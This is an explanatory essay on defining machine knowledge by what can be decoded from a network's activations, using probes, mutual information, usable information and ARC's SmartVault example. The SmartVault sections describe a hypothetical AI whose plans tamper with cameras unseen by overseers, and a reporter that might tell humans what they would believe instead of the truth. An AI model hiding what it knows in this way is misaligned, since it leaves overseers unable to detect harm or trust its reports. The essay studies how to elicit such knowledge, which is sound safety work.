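# Defining what a neural network knows by what can be decoded from it

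## Why a definition of machine knowledge is needed, and what decoding means

A neural network is a program whose behaviour comes from a very large set of numbers that a training process has adjusted, rather than from rules that a programmer wrote. When researchers say that such a network "knows" a fact about its input, they often mean that they can recover the fact from the numbers it computes while producing its output. This is called decoding. Defining knowledge this way lets researchers measure it, but the result depends on who does the decoding and how much work they are allowed to put in. The definition matters in practice for AI safety, because people want to find out whether a system had registered a danger that its overseers couldn't see.

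The usual illustration is the SmartVault, an imaginary building described in *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center (ARC). The vault guards a diamond with too many sensors and mechanical devices for a person to operate, so an AI operates them. The AI's core is a predictor, a network that takes in the camera footage so far and a proposed sequence of actions, and produces the footage the camera would record if the vault carried those actions out. People judge which predicted footage looks good, a model learns to imitate their judgments, and a search procedure goes through many plans and picks one that scores well.

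Some of those plans protect the diamond. Others replace it with a fake, or tamper with the camera so that it keeps showing the diamond after the diamond is gone. All the plans look equally good on screen, and they are too complicated for anyone to follow step by step.

The predictor seems to know about the tampering. Christiano and colleagues reason that it could hardly have correctly forecast what the camera would show, after the camera had stopped showing the room, without taking the tampering into account. But one correct forecast isn't enough to establish this, because a predictor that forecast a diamond on its pedestal for every plan would also be right about this one without having detected a thief. Accuracy across many plans, including those where the trick goes wrong, is better evidence. In one variant in the report, the thief puts up a fake screen that later rips, and a predictor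 that forecasts the rip has presumably kept track of the screen.

Christiano and colleagues don't want to rely on the owner installing more cameras, partly because a clever enough plan might defeat all of them, and partly because continually adding sensors to protect a diamond from its own security system is unstable. They would rather ask the predictor ordinary questions, such as whether the diamond is still in the room. Nobody has to settle what the AI wants, or whether it is lying, to ask these questions. In its announcement of the report, ARC says the hard part is learning to map between the AI's model of the world and a human's.

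### What hangs on the word

The strictest safety standard would require that a system never act in a way that ends in catastrophe, whatever the circumstances. A commenter on *learning with catastrophes*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, pointed out that this assumes there is some way of behaving that never ends in catastrophe, whatever happens. A system that flips an ordinary light switch violates the standard if somebody secretly wired the switch to a bomb. A more reasonable standard forbids only knowingly catastrophic action, and applying it requires a test for knowing. A test that attributes knowledge too readily would fault the system for missing facts that no computer on Earth could have worked out from its inputs, while one that attributes it too sparingly would excuse the SmartVault because the predictor never put the tampering into words.

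The 2021 report relies on the word just as heavily. Its formally stated goal is a model that never answers a question in a way it unambiguously "knows" to be worse than another. Christiano and colleagues say that defining knowledge is the core of the problem, but they decline to define it and don't expect a formal definition until someone has solved the problem. Until then, they rely on human judgment to decide whether a model knows something, which they admit is unsatisfying.

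Their reason is practical. In their method, a "builder" proposes a way of training an AI to answer honestly, and a "breaker" looks for a case where the training fails. Every proposal they had examined failed on some case where the AI plainly knew better, so a sharper definition would not have changed any of the verdicts. They thought the field would have made a lot of progress by the time a proposal was good enough for people to argue about whether the AI really knew. In the meantime, they offer some informal criteria, which they don't claim are necessary conditions.

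That seems a sensible way to run a research programme. It works less well for a safety standard, because the people who apply one have to judge whatever cases turn up and can't choose the clear ones. The report itself mentions an unclear case, in which the predictor sees an encrypted message and inferring the original text would be prohibitively difficult. The text is in some sense there in the input, but intuition gives little guidance on whether the predictor knows it.

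### Activations, probes and reporters

A network processes its input in stages called layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers from the layer before and computes a new list. Decoding uses these intermediate numbers, which are called activations. In a large language model, the list for a single word can contain thousands of numbers, and any one of them may not mean anything by itself.

The plainest tool for decoding them is a probe, a small model that learns from labelled examples to predict some fact from the activations. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the inner workings of networks, give the standard form of a linear probe:

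ŷ = g(Wh + b)

Here h is the list of activations at one layer, the probe learns the weights W and the offset b, and g turns the resulting score into a prediction. Suppose the fact is whether a maths problem has a solution, and the layer has only two activations (unrealistically few). The trained probe has weights of 1.5 and 0.5 and an offset of −1. For a problem that produces activations of 2 and −1, the score is 1.5 × 2 + 0.5 × (−1) − 1 = 1.5. The usual choice of g, the logistic function, converts 1.5 into a probability of about 0.82 that the problem has a solution.

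*Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026) describes real probes for this same fact. One kind of probe predicts from a language model's activations whether a problem is solvable, and another predicts whether the model will say it is. Both scored well above chance on held-out problems in every model tested, though what the model would say was always easier to decode. The two kinds of probe also relied on different directions in activation space, so the model seems to represent whether a problem is solvable separately from whether it will say so.

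*The Shape of Wisdom* (2026) reviews earlier work and reports that a model's internal states often encode more than its output shows, but that this gap is close to zero on multiple-choice tests of general knowledge such as MMLU.

As Barez and colleagues explain, high probe accuracy means that a fact can be decoded from the activations, but not that the network relies on it. The fact may be left over from earlier processing. Low accuracy is harder to interpret, because either the activations lack the fact or the probe was too simple to extract it.

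A probe answers one question that its trainer chose in advance, while a reporter uses the network's activations to answer many questions in ordinary language. In the SmartVault example, the reporter is an extra output section attached to the predictor. It shares the part of the predictor's computation that infers what is happening, and it is trained on questions that people can answer with confidence. The hope is that its answers will remain honest where people can't check them, but Christiano and colleagues' main worry is that it will learn to say what a human would believe instead.

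Researchers have since built something like these reporters. Barez and colleagues describe one method, called LatentQA. Researchers give a language model an instruction, such as to reply with a brief sense of "triumphant hubris", and save the activations it produces. They then train a second model to answer questions about those activations without seeing the text of the instruction. If asked how the first model crafts its responses, the second model should answer that they convey self-assured victory.

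All of these are decoders. A decoder is any procedure that takes a network's activations and returns a fact. It can be as small as a probe with two weights or as large as a reporter the same size as the network.

### Measuring information in bits

Information theory offers a way to say how much the activations have to do with a fact before anyone has built a decoder. Barez and colleagues note that researchers often use it to estimate how strongly a representation encodes some property. The starting point is entropy, which measures uncertainty. If a fact Y can take several values y, each with probability p(y), its entropy is

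H(Y) = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y)

and the unit is the bit. A fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit, and a certainty has an entropy of zero. The mutual information between Y and some other variable X is the number of bits by which seeing X reduces the uncertainty about Y:

I(X; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X)

where H(Y|X) is the uncertainty that remains, on average, once X is in view.

Suppose that half of the SmartVault's candidate plans involve tampering, and that the predictor's activations always leave an ideal observer 90 per cent sure, one way or the other, whether a given plan does. Then

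H(Y) = −0.5 log₂ 0.5 − 0.5 log₂ 0.5 = 1 bit

I(X; Y) = 1 − (−0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1) ≈ 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits

so the activations carry a little over half of what there is to learn about the tampering.

These formulas assume an ideal observer and ignore how much computation the observer would need. H(Y|X) is the uncertainty that remains for someone who knows all the relevant probabilities and can work out every consequence of X, however long that takes. This idealisation may be harmless for tampering, but it matters a great deal for some other facts. Simple arithmetic is enough to construct an example.

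### The factor example

A network receives a whole number N that is the product of two different odd primes and leaves remainder 1 when divided by 4. Every odd prime leaves remainder 1 or 3. If one prime left 1 and the other left 3, N would leave 3, so the two primes must leave the same remainder. The fact Y is whether that remainder is 1 or 3. For 65 = 5 × 13, it is 1, and for 21 = 3 × 7, it is 3.

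Anyone can factor N and read off Y when the numbers are this small, but mathematicians assume that finding Y is hard when they have many hundreds of digits. This assumption is closely related to the one behind RSA, a widely used form of encryption that is secure only as long as nobody can recover two large secret primes from their product. The assumption about Y is slightly stronger, because anyone who can factor N can find Y, but there might also be a way to find Y without finding the primes. No efficient way of doing so is publicly known.

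How long N must be to resist factoring changes as attacks improve. In September 2026 Stephen Weis, an engineer at Anthropic, used the company's Claude model to adapt existing factoring software and factored an 896-bit number, which has 270 digits, in ten days with about 30 GPU-years of computing (Eisele, 2026, *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?*). In November Google DeepMind's AI agents found cheaper attacks on 1,024-bit RSA keys, though keys of 2,048 bits and above remain secure (Kovacs, 2026, *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack*). A reasonable size for N is 2,048 bits, or about 617 digits.

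It is unclear how long factoring will remain hard. Newsroom America's *Rumors of AI Factoring Breakthrough Stir Encryption Fears* (2026) covered rumors in late November that an AI company had privately found a much faster way to factor, though no evidence had appeared. A few days later, US security agencies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptographic systems now in use. The agencies didn't identify the systems and saw no immediate and widespread threat (Matishak and Martin, *Feds*, 2026). Experts interviewed for Geller's *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (2026) saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption. Shor's algorithm, a known method, factors quickly but needs a kind of quantum computer nobody has yet built. So "hard" here means hard for existing machines using published methods, and nobody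 has proved even that much. If factoring turned out to be easy, the example would need a different hard problem, but it would raise the same question.

Large primes split almost evenly between the two remainders, so for a random N, Y is very nearly a coin toss and H(Y) is 1 bit. But N has only one pair of prime factors, so an ideal observer who sees N has no uncertainty about Y. H(Y|N) is therefore 0, and the mutual information between N and Y is the full 1 bit. By the data processing inequality, nothing the network computes from N can carry more information about Y than N does. Yet as far as anyone knows, a person with an ordinary computer and the same 617 digits can do no better than guess Y at random.

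Whether a network that has read N knows Y depends on the definition of "knows", although in the SmartVault most definitions would probably give the same answer. Four definitions are worth separating. The first is that the network's activations determine the fact, so some function can recover it, however much computation that takes. The second is that a decoder of limited power, such as a linear probe, can read the fact from the activations. The third is that the network's own later computation uses the fact to produce its output. The fourth is that an honest reporter with access to the activations could state the fact with little computation beyond what the network already does.

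## The view that a network knows whatever its activations determine

Unrestricted decodability, the broadest of the four definitions, puts no limit on how much computation the decoder may use, so a network knows whatever its activations determine. This is attractive for overseeing the SmartVault because it avoids mistaking a probe's failure for the predictor's ignorance. For example, the predictor's activations might encode tampering in a tangled form that a linear probe can't read. An overseer who concluded from the probe's failure that the predictor didn't know about the tampering could approve a plan that loses the diamond.

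### Why a probe should be as powerful as possible

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) gave this view a precise form in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*. They treated probing as an attempt to estimate I(X; Y), the mutual information between the activations X and a fact Y. Nobody can compute this directly, because it depends on p(y|x), the true probability of each answer given the activations. Researchers can instead train a probe to estimate these probabilities and score its estimates, q(y|x), by their cross-entropy H_q(Y|X), the average of −log₂ q(y|x) over the correct answers. The score is low when the probe gives the correct answers high probability.

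Splitting the logarithm shows how the score relates to the true uncertainty:

H_q(Y|X) = −E[log₂ q(y|x)]

= −E[log₂ p(y|x)] + E[log₂ (p(y|x) / q(y|x))]

= H(Y|X) + KL

Here E is an average over cases, and KL (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far the probe's probabilities are from the true ones. KL is never negative, so the cross-entropy is never smaller than H(Y|X), and therefore

I(X; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X) ≥ H(Y) − H_q(Y|X)

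The right-hand side contains only things that researchers can estimate from data.

In the earlier SmartVault calculation, the predictor's activations left an ideal observer 90 per cent sure about tampering and carried 0.53 bits. An underconfident probe that picks the same answers but reports only 80 per cent confidence has a cross-entropy of −0.9 log₂ 0.8 − 0.1 log₂ 0.2 ≈ 0.52 bits, which shows that the activations carry at least 0.48 bits. An overconfident probe that reports 99 per cent has a cross-entropy of about 0.68 bits and shows only that they carry at least 0.32. Both probes are right nine times out of ten, as the ideal observer is, but they detect less of the information because their reported confidence doesn't match their accuracy.

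A better probe raises this lower bound, but no probe can raise it above the true value. So Pimentel and colleagues advise using the best-performing probe available, however complex it is. Many researchers at the time preferred simple probes because they worried that a complex one might learn the task by itself instead of revealing what the network had learned. Pimentel and colleagues called this distinction a false dichotomy. A probe can learn to predict a property from the activations only if they carry information about it, so in their terms learning the task is no different from finding the answer encoded in the activations.

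Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, defended the dichotomy by rearranging the same equation:

H_q(Y|X) = H(Y) − I(X; Y) + KL

A probe's cross-entropy can be low because the activations are informative, which makes I(X; Y) large, or because the probe has learned the task well, which makes KL small. The score alone doesn't separate the two. If a probe does better on one network than on another, the first network's activations may be more informative, or the probe may have fitted them better. But the score can't fall below H(Y) − I(X; Y), however good the probe is, so a low enough score proves that the activations contain information about Y.

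### Knowledge without stored sentences

The same idea appeared in AI long before anyone probed a language model. In *Formal Theories Of Knowledge In AI and Robotics*, Rosenschein (1985) described an approach called situated automata, which analyses knowledge through the relation between a machine's state and the state of its environment. He contrasted it with what he described as the prevailing view, that a machine knows a fact if it stores a sentence expressing the fact or can derive such a sentence from others it stores.

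Fagin, Halpern and Vardi (1986), in *What Can Machines Know?*, state the definition exactly. A global state describes the environment and every component of a system. A component knows p if p is true in all the global states in which that component's own state is the same as it is now. For example, if a smoke alarm has a single internal switch that is on only when there is smoke in the room, then by this definition the alarm knows that there is smoke whenever the switch is on, although nothing inside it contains the word "smoke". If steam can also turn the switch on, the alarm knows only that there is smoke or steam.

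For a neural network, the component's state is its activations. The component knows p, on this definition, when p is true in every situation that could have produced those activations. An ideal observer who sees the activations would be certain of p in exactly those cases. Mutual information extends the idea to partial certainty and averages it over inputs.

This notion is useful for engineers. If a robot's state is the same whether a door is open or shut, no program that runs from that state can respond to the difference. Rosenschein and Kaelbling (1986), in *The synthesis of digital machines with provable epistemic properties*, showed that machines could satisfy the laws of S5, a standard logic of knowledge, without storing any formulas. But Fagin and colleagues describe the notion as external, meaning a tool for a designer reasoning about the system. They add that a process can't answer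 questions on the basis of what it knows in this sense. That limitation matters a great deal to the SmartVault's owner, who wants to ask the predictor questions.

### How all networks come to know the same things

The definition's main problem follows from the data processing inequality. For any function c,

I(c(X); Y) ≤ I(X; Y)

An ideal observer who has X can always compute c(X), so having only c(X) can't leave that observer better informed. Let S be a network's input. The activations X are a function of S, so

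I(X; Y) ≤ I(S; Y)

and the network can't add anything to what its input already contains about Y.

Now assume that distinct inputs always produce distinct activations. Some function g then recovers the input from the activations, so that S = g(X). Applying the inequality to g gives

I(S; Y) = I(g(X); Y) ≤ I(X; Y)

Together, the two results imply that I(X; Y) = I(S; Y). The activations carry exactly as much information about a fact as the input does, whatever that fact is. Pimentel and colleagues proved this for BERT, a Google language model that researchers often probed at the time, under the heading "You Know Nothing, BERT". They concluded that, under their own definition of probing, searching BERT's activations for grammar is nonsensical because the answer is known in advance.

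The argument depends on the assumption that distinct inputs produce distinct activations. Pimentel and colleagues thought this assumption mild because there are only countably many sentences but uncountably many possible activations, so two sentences would be extremely unlikely to produce exactly the same ones. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues later proved it for decoder-only transformers, the design behind most large language models, in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025).

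Their proof takes two different prompts and treats the distance between their last-position activations as a function of the network's weights. This function is real-analytic (smooth in a strong sense), so it is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of measure zero, which a random draw has probability zero of landing in. The proof constructs weights that give the two prompts different activations, so the function isn't zero everywhere. A network with random initial weights therefore gives the two prompts different activations with probability one. This remains true after gradient descent, because a training step can stretch or bend a region of possible weights but can't flatten it into a set of measure zero.

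Nikolaou and colleagues also searched six real models for different prompts that produce identical activations. They compared the activations from 100,000 prompts, about 5 billion pairs, and found no match. They then took the ten prompts with the closest activations, appended every token (word or word fragment) in the vocabulary to each, and compared more than 343 billion pairs per model, again finding no match. Their algorithm, SIPIT, recovers the prompt from the activations. It starts at the first position, tries candidate tokens until one reproduces the observed activations, and then moves to the next position. On 100 prompts of 20 tokens each, it recovered every token from the activations of the small language model GPT-2 in an average of 28 seconds. It needs the activations at every position in a layer, although the proof shows that those at the last position alone determine the prompt.

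This view has consequences that are hard to accept. The proof covers random initial weights, so an untrained network would know everything about an input that it knows after training. A device that copies its input into memory would know just as much. Later layers can't carry more information about the input than earlier ones, so a network would gain no knowledge of the input by processing it.

Suppose, for instance, that the input is the name of a country and Y is its capital. Given the facts about the world, the name determines the capital, so the activations of an untrained network carry full information about the capital even though the network has never processed any text about the country.

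The situated-automata version can handle this case. A designer can treat the weights as part of the network's state and include among the possible worlds one in which the capital of France is Lyon and the training text reflects that. The trained network would have had different weights in that world, so its actual state rules Lyon out. The untrained network would have had the same weights in either world, so it knows nothing about which city is the capital. With a suitable choice of possible worlds, this version therefore distinguishes what trained and untrained networks know about facts that could have been otherwise.

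### The factor example and logical omniscience

No such choice helps with arithmetic, because the 617-digit product N has the same factors in every possible world. N carries one full bit of information about Y, the remainder its factors leave when divided by 4. If a network takes N as input and distinct inputs give distinct activations, its activations carry that full bit too.

Suppose three networks read N. One has random weights, one copies the digits, and one uses some undiscovered method to work out Y and stores the answer in a single activation. Each carries one bit about Y, so on this definition they know it equally well, but anybody could learn the answer only from the third. Inverting the other two doesn't help. Given the activations at every position, SIPIT could recover the digits of N from a language model, but whoever ran it would still need to factor N.

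The example also shows that the method Pimentel and colleagues recommend for estimating mutual information can fall far short of the true value. Labelled examples are easy to make, because anyone can choose two suitable primes, multiply them and write down the remainder. A researcher could therefore train a large probe on a billion cases. As far as anyone publicly knows, the probe would still do no better than guess. Its cross-entropy would stay at about 1 bit, so the lower bound on the mutual information would be about 1 − 1 = 0 bits, when the true value is 1 bit. The KL term would account for the entire difference. Using the best probe is still sound advice for getting a lower bound, but the best probe anyone can build may reveal none of the information that the definition counts as knowledge.

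Philosophers call this difficulty the problem of logical omniscience. It goes back to Jaakko Hintikka's *Knowledge and Belief* (1962), which held that an agent knows a proposition if the proposition is true in every possible world compatible with the agent's information. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Logic* (2019) gives the example of Zoe, who can hear a hen clucking in a yard that she can't see. She knows that there is a hen but not whether there is also a dog, because the dog never barks, and worlds with and without it fit what she hears.

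This standard is strict for facts about dogs but far too lax for mathematics. A mathematical truth holds in every possible world, so it holds in every world compatible with what Zoe hears, and by this standard she knows it. By the same reasoning, she knows every logical consequence of anything she knows. A network that has read N knows Y in the same sense that Zoe knows all of arithmetic.

Hintikka responded that someone who accepts the premises of a valid argument but rejects its conclusion holds an indefensible position, because other people could argue them out of it using only what they already accept. This fits the factor example, since anyone who is shown the two primes can quickly multiply them and check the result. But somebody has to find the primes first, and Hintikka's standard doesn't account for that work. It describes what a reasoner is committed to, whereas a safety standard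 has to be based on what a system had worked out.

Robert Stalnaker, who also analysed belief in terms of possible worlds, suggested that a person who seems ignorant of a mathematical truth is really ignorant of what some sentence means. On this view, a person who can't tell whether "the factors of N leave remainder 1" is true doesn't know whether the sentence expresses the necessary truth or a necessary falsehood. This keeps the theory consistent, but finding out which proposition the sentence expresses is exactly as hard as finding Y.

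### BERT in eleven languages

Pimentel and colleagues had argued that the search made little sense on their definition, but they still measured how much more BERT's activations reveal about grammar than a simple baseline does. They used a multilingual version of BERT and two tasks, labeling each word's part of speech and labeling the grammatical relation between two linked words, such as subject or object. The baseline was fastText, which assigns a word the same list of numbers in every sentence, so "love" gets the same numbers as a noun and as a verb.

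They defined BERT's gain as the information in its activations minus the information in the baseline:

gain = I(X; Y) − I(c(X); Y)

where c turns the activations for a word into its fixed fastText numbers. Such a function exists if the activations determine the word, and so the data processing inequality guarantees that the gain is never negative. For each estimate, they trained 50 neural-network probes of varying sizes and kept the one that did best on validation data.

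| Language and task | Uncertainty before probing (bits) | Left after fastText | Left after BERT | Estimated gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English, part of speech | 3.61 | 0.39 | 0.23 | 4.4% |
| Korean, part of speech | 3.04 | 0.60 | 0.33 | 8.8% |
| Turkish, part of speech | 3.03 | 0.23 | 0.36 | −4.2% |
| English, grammatical relation | 4.48 | 1.00 | 0.45 | 12.2% |
| Turkish, grammatical relation | 3.95 | 1.17 | 1.12 | 1.2% |

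The gain of 12.2 per cent for English grammatical relations was the largest in any language on either task. Six of the eleven estimates for parts of speech were negative, though the one for Telugu was almost zero.

A negative gain is impossible in theory, but an estimate can still come out negative because it is the difference between two lower bounds. Each bound falls short of the truth by its own probe's KL term, so

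estimated gain = true gain − KL for the BERT probe + KL for the fastText probe

In Turkish, the estimated gain for parts of speech was −0.13 bits, meaning that the probe did better with fastText's numbers than with BERT's, although in theory fastText's contain no information that BERT's lack. The true gain and the fastText probe's KL can't be negative, so, sampling error aside, the BERT probe must have missed at least 0.13 bits of the available information. Pimentel and colleagues attribute such results to the difficulty of learning the necessary functions from a finite training set. The amount of data can't be the whole explanation, because Finnish had a negative gain with about 163,000 training words and Marathi had a positive one with about 3,000.

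### The computer and its case

AI alignment researchers have run into the same problem when trying to define knowledge for physical objects in general. In one example, a shipping container holds an object and a computer with a camera. The computer scans the container, finds the object and records its position. If someone repeats this many times with the object in different places, the computer's memory will have high mutual information with the object's position. So far the definition works well, and no one needs to understand how the computer stores positions to use it.

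But the light that reaches the camera also falls on the computer's metal case, where it excites electrons and disturbs chemical bonds in ways that depend on where the object is. The case therefore has mutual information with the object's position too. It seems wrong to say that the case knows where the object is, since nothing can use the traces left in the metal.

One reply is that noise removes much of this information. The state of the metal case also depends on heat, stray light and many other influences that an observer doesn't know. The extreme case is a one-time pad, which encrypts a message by combining it with a random key of the same length. Without the key, the result has no mutual information with the message. Similarly, an observer who is uncertain about these other influences may learn very little from the metal's electrons. The traces in the metal are also so fine that any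 loss of measurement precision would make them undetectable, while the record in the computer's memory would still be readable.

That answer explains well why the information in that case is smaller than it first appears, but it doesn't carry over to a neural network. A network's activations follow from its input and weights, researchers have both, and no unknown key scrambles the result. In the factor example there is no noise, and the information about Y is complete and exact. The amount of computation required stops anyone from reading it, and mutual information leaves computation out by design.

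### Lossy layers, rounding and baselines

Someone who wants to keep the definition could dispute the assumption that distinct inputs produce distinct activations, since many of a network's operations discard information. Normalisation, for example, rescales a list of numbers and loses their original scale. Nikolaou and colleagues answer that such operations merge points in a continuous space, but the possible prompts occupy only finitely many points in that space, and the operations almost never merge two of those. But a network can't tell two words apart if its designer gives them identical starting numbers, and a layer consisting of one yes-or-no value can carry only one bit.

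Even so, lossy layers would only make what a network knows depend on how faithfully it stores N, rather than on whether it has worked out the factors. A network that dropped half the digits of N might lose its information about Y, but it would regain that information by storing all the digits, which it could do without making any progress on the factors.

Rounding raises a more practical doubt, since the proof treats activations as exact real numbers and computers store them with limited precision. von Strauss (2025), in *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, worked out when rounding is harmless. Suppose a layer has d activations, any two prompts under study are at least a distance m apart, and the computer rounds each activation to the nearest multiple of a step δ. Each activation moves by at most δ/2, so the whole list moves by at most √d × δ/2. Two prompts can't meet if each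 moves less than half the distance between them, which means that rounding is safe whenever

δ < m/√d

In the tests by Nikolaou and colleagues, the two closest prompts were 0.62 apart in the last layer of Llama-3.1-8B, an open language model from Meta. That layer has 4,096 activations at each position, so any step below 0.62/√4,096 ≈ 0.0097 would keep all the tested prompts distinct.

Coarser rounding causes some collisions. von Strauss ran models with up to 8 billion weights on prompts drawn from 100,000 texts and found no collisions at full precision or with 8-bit activations, but a modest number at 4 bits, mostly in deeper layers. These results concern ordinary English prompts and don't settle what happens with every possible input. But a few collisions remove only a little information, and 4,096 activations at 4 bits each can hold 16,384 bits, eight times what it takes to write down N.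 Rounding might mean that a particular network's activations no longer determine N, but it gives no general reason to deny that networks know Y.

The remaining reply is to accept that every network has this information and to credit a network only with what it has beyond some baseline. The BERT experiment used fastText as its baseline. With perfect probes, though, the gain over fastText's fixed numbers for a word is just the information that the rest of the sentence adds to the word itself. As Pimentel and colleagues acknowledge, this gain is a fact about the language, and it would be the same for any network that preserved the sentence.

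Researchers often use an untrained copy of the same network as a baseline, which seems fairer. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reviews studies in which probes recovered significant information even from networks with random weights, which is a good reason to make the comparison. By the theorem, however, the true difference in information between the trained and untrained networks is exactly zero. A probe that does better on the trained network does so because training has put the fact in a form that this probe can learn to read. The comparison is therefore informative only because the probe is limited. Pimentel and colleagues ended by urging researchers to study ease of extraction instead. They identified only one possible attempt to define it, a 2020 paper by Xu and colleagues on usable information, which measures what a decoder from a restricted set can achieve.

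## The view that a network knows what a limited decoder can read

On the second definition, a network knows a fact only if a decoder with limited computing power can recover it from the network's activations. This is close to how people use the word "know" about one another. Someone who glances at a sudoku has seen enough to determine every missing digit, but nobody would say they know the solution until they have worked it out.

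### Explicit information and algorithmic knowledge

One proposal in the philosophy of cognitive science is that a representation encodes information more explicitly the less computation a given creature needs to extract it. The numeral "5", "the fifth root of 3,125" and "the seventeenth root of 762,939,453,125" all determine the same number, but each encodes it less explicitly than the one before. Explicitness is therefore a matter of degree, although one version of the proposal counts information as explicit only if the creature can extract it in constant time, that is, in a time that doesn't grow with the size of the representation.

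Knowing something doesn't depend on being able to put it into words. A person who hears a noise may know exactly where it came from but be able to show this only by pointing. Conversely, "Police police police police police" is a grammatical English sentence, but most readers have to work hard to extract its meaning. The SmartVault's predictor could therefore represent tampering explicitly without having any words for it.

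The measure also depends on the individual, since someone who has memorised the powers of five can recall the seventeenth root without calculating it. For a neural network, it is unclear whether to count the network's effort or the probe's, because the probe is a separate program that a researcher trains. The second definition counts the probe's effort and treats it as a guide to how accessible the fact is.

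Halpern, Moses and Vardi, in *Algorithmic Knowledge*, built computation into the logic of knowledge. They divide an agent's state into its data, ℓ, and an algorithm, A, that the agent uses to work out what it knows. The agent has algorithmic knowledge of a fact p when

A(p, ℓ) = "Yes"

The algorithm may also return "No", or "?" if it can't determine the answer. Suppose two people receive the same encrypted message, and only one has the key. In the possible-worlds sense, both know what the message says, because the encrypted text determines it. But only the person with the key has an efficient algorithm for decrypting it, so only that person has algorithmic knowledge of the contents. The framework doesn't require an agent to know all the consequences of what it knows, so it avoids the problem of logical omniscience.

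Halpern and colleagues require the algorithm an agent uses to answer a question to be part of the agent's state. Without this requirement, an agent would know a fact whenever some fast algorithm gave the right answer. Such an algorithm always exists for a yes-or-no question, because either the one that always answers "Yes" or the one that always answers "No" is correct. Any agent could run both, but it would still need to know which to use. Halpern and colleagues also point out that an algorithm can be wrong, in which case its "Yes" amounts only to a belief. An algorithm is sound if it answers "Yes" only when the agent's data establish the fact, and "No" only when they don't.

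Few probes are sound in this strict sense, because even good ones make mistakes. *Probabilistic Algorithmic Knowledge* (Halpern and Pucella, 2005) extends the framework to randomised algorithms whose answers may be wrong, and treats those answers as evidence about the fact. This describes a probe that is right nine times out of ten better than the strict definition does.

Another way to rule out the trivial algorithms is to ask about whole families of questions. Many people can quickly confirm that 43 × 37 = 1,591 but can't quickly name the prime factors of 1,591, even though the two answers have the same content. If knowing means having a fast method that works for every question of a certain kind, this difference makes sense, because people have such a method for multiplying but not for factoring.

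The trouble is that a single question belongs to many families, some harder than others. Whether 432,150 is composite (not prime) is an instance of deciding whether a large number is composite, which people find hard, and also of deciding whether a large number ending in 0 is composite, which is very easy. Similarly, finding Y, the remainder that N's prime factors leave when divided by 4, appears to be hard when N is the product of two large random primes. It would be easy if one of the primes were always below 100, because a decoder could try every prime in that range. Whether a limited decoder can read a fact therefore depends on which inputs it has to handle.

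### The waterfall that plays chess

Philosophers including Hilary Putnam and John Searle have argued that almost any physical object can be described as carrying out almost any computation. For example, a waterfall has many possible starting states, and the laws of physics lead each one to a different final state. If we label each starting state with a chess position and its final state with a good move in that position, the waterfall plays chess under this labelling. Searle concluded that a computation has meaning only relative to an outside observer.

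The labelling is an unrestricted decoder, and computational complexity theory, the study of how much time and memory problems require, suggests a reply. To win a game with the waterfall's help, someone would need an efficient way to turn the position on the board into a starting state, and an efficient way to read a move from the final state. Any procedure that did this would almost certainly have to find the good move by itself, so it would play just as well without the waterfall. This conjecture is unproved, but it suggests a practical test, which is to take the object away and see whether the decoder does any worse.

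Complexity theorists had to avoid a similar difficulty when they defined the hardest problems that computers can solve in polynomial time (time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length). Roughly, a problem counts as hardest if every other problem in the class can be translated into it. But if the translating program may itself use polynomial time, every problem in the class qualifies, because the program can solve the original problem itself, without relying on the target problem. The usual remedy is to allow only programs too weak to do this, such as those with very little memory.

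The same principle applies to decoders. A decoder that could factor 617-digit numbers would recover Y from a network that had only copied the digits of N, but it could recover Y equally well from the digits alone. If a decoder is too weak to find Y from the digits but can recover it from the activations, the network must have done some of the computation.

### Usable information

*A Theory of Usable Information under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) turned this idea into a measure in bits. It starts with a predictive family, V, the set of decoders an observer may use. Each decoder f takes either the activations x or no input, written ∅, and returns a probability for every possible value of the fact Y. The probability it gives to y when the input is x is written f[x](y).

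V must also satisfy a condition called optional ignorance. If a decoder in V can output a particular set of probabilities, V must also contain a decoder that outputs those probabilities for every input. This means the observer can always ignore the activations. A linear probe can do this by setting all its weights to zero.

The uncertainty that remains for this observer is the lowest average cost that any decoder in V can achieve:

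H_V(Y|X) = min over f in V of E[−log₂ f[x](y)]

H_V(Y|∅) = min over f in V of E[−log₂ f[∅](y)]

(Strictly, these are the values that decoders in V can get as close to as they like, since there may be no single best one.) The usable information, or V-information, is the difference:

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y|∅) − H_V(Y|X)

Optional ignorance guarantees that V-information is never negative. The observer can ignore the activations and predict as well as it would with no input, so H_V(Y|X) can't be greater than H_V(Y|∅).

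The connection with mutual information follows from Pimentel and colleagues' equation for a probe's cross-entropy, H_q(Y|X) = H(Y|X) + KL. If V contains every possible function, it contains the one that reports the true probabilities, and the KL term is zero. Then H_V(Y|X) = H(Y|X) and H_V(Y|∅) = H(Y), so V-information is exactly mutual information. If V is smaller but can still report the true overall frequencies of Y when it has no input, then

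I_V(X → Y) = I(X; Y) − (the smallest KL that any decoder in V can achieve)

Pimentel and colleagues treated the KL term as an error that a better probe would reduce. Xu and colleagues include it in the quantity they measure, because information that no permitted decoder can extract is useless to the observer. Some familiar statistics are special cases of V-information. For example, if V contains linear predictors with Gaussian errors of a fixed size, V-information equals the total variance multiplied by R², the share of variance that a linear regression explains.

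V-information doesn't obey the data processing inequality. Let X be an encrypted message, t the decryption procedure, Y the topic of the message and V a set of ordinary text classifiers. Then

I_V(t(X) → Y) > I_V(X → Y) ≈ 0

Decryption adds nothing to the mutual information, but it lets the classifiers use information that they couldn't use before. Limiting the decoder removes the oddest consequences of unrestricted decodability, since a later layer can then know more than an earlier one, and training can add to what a network knows about its input.

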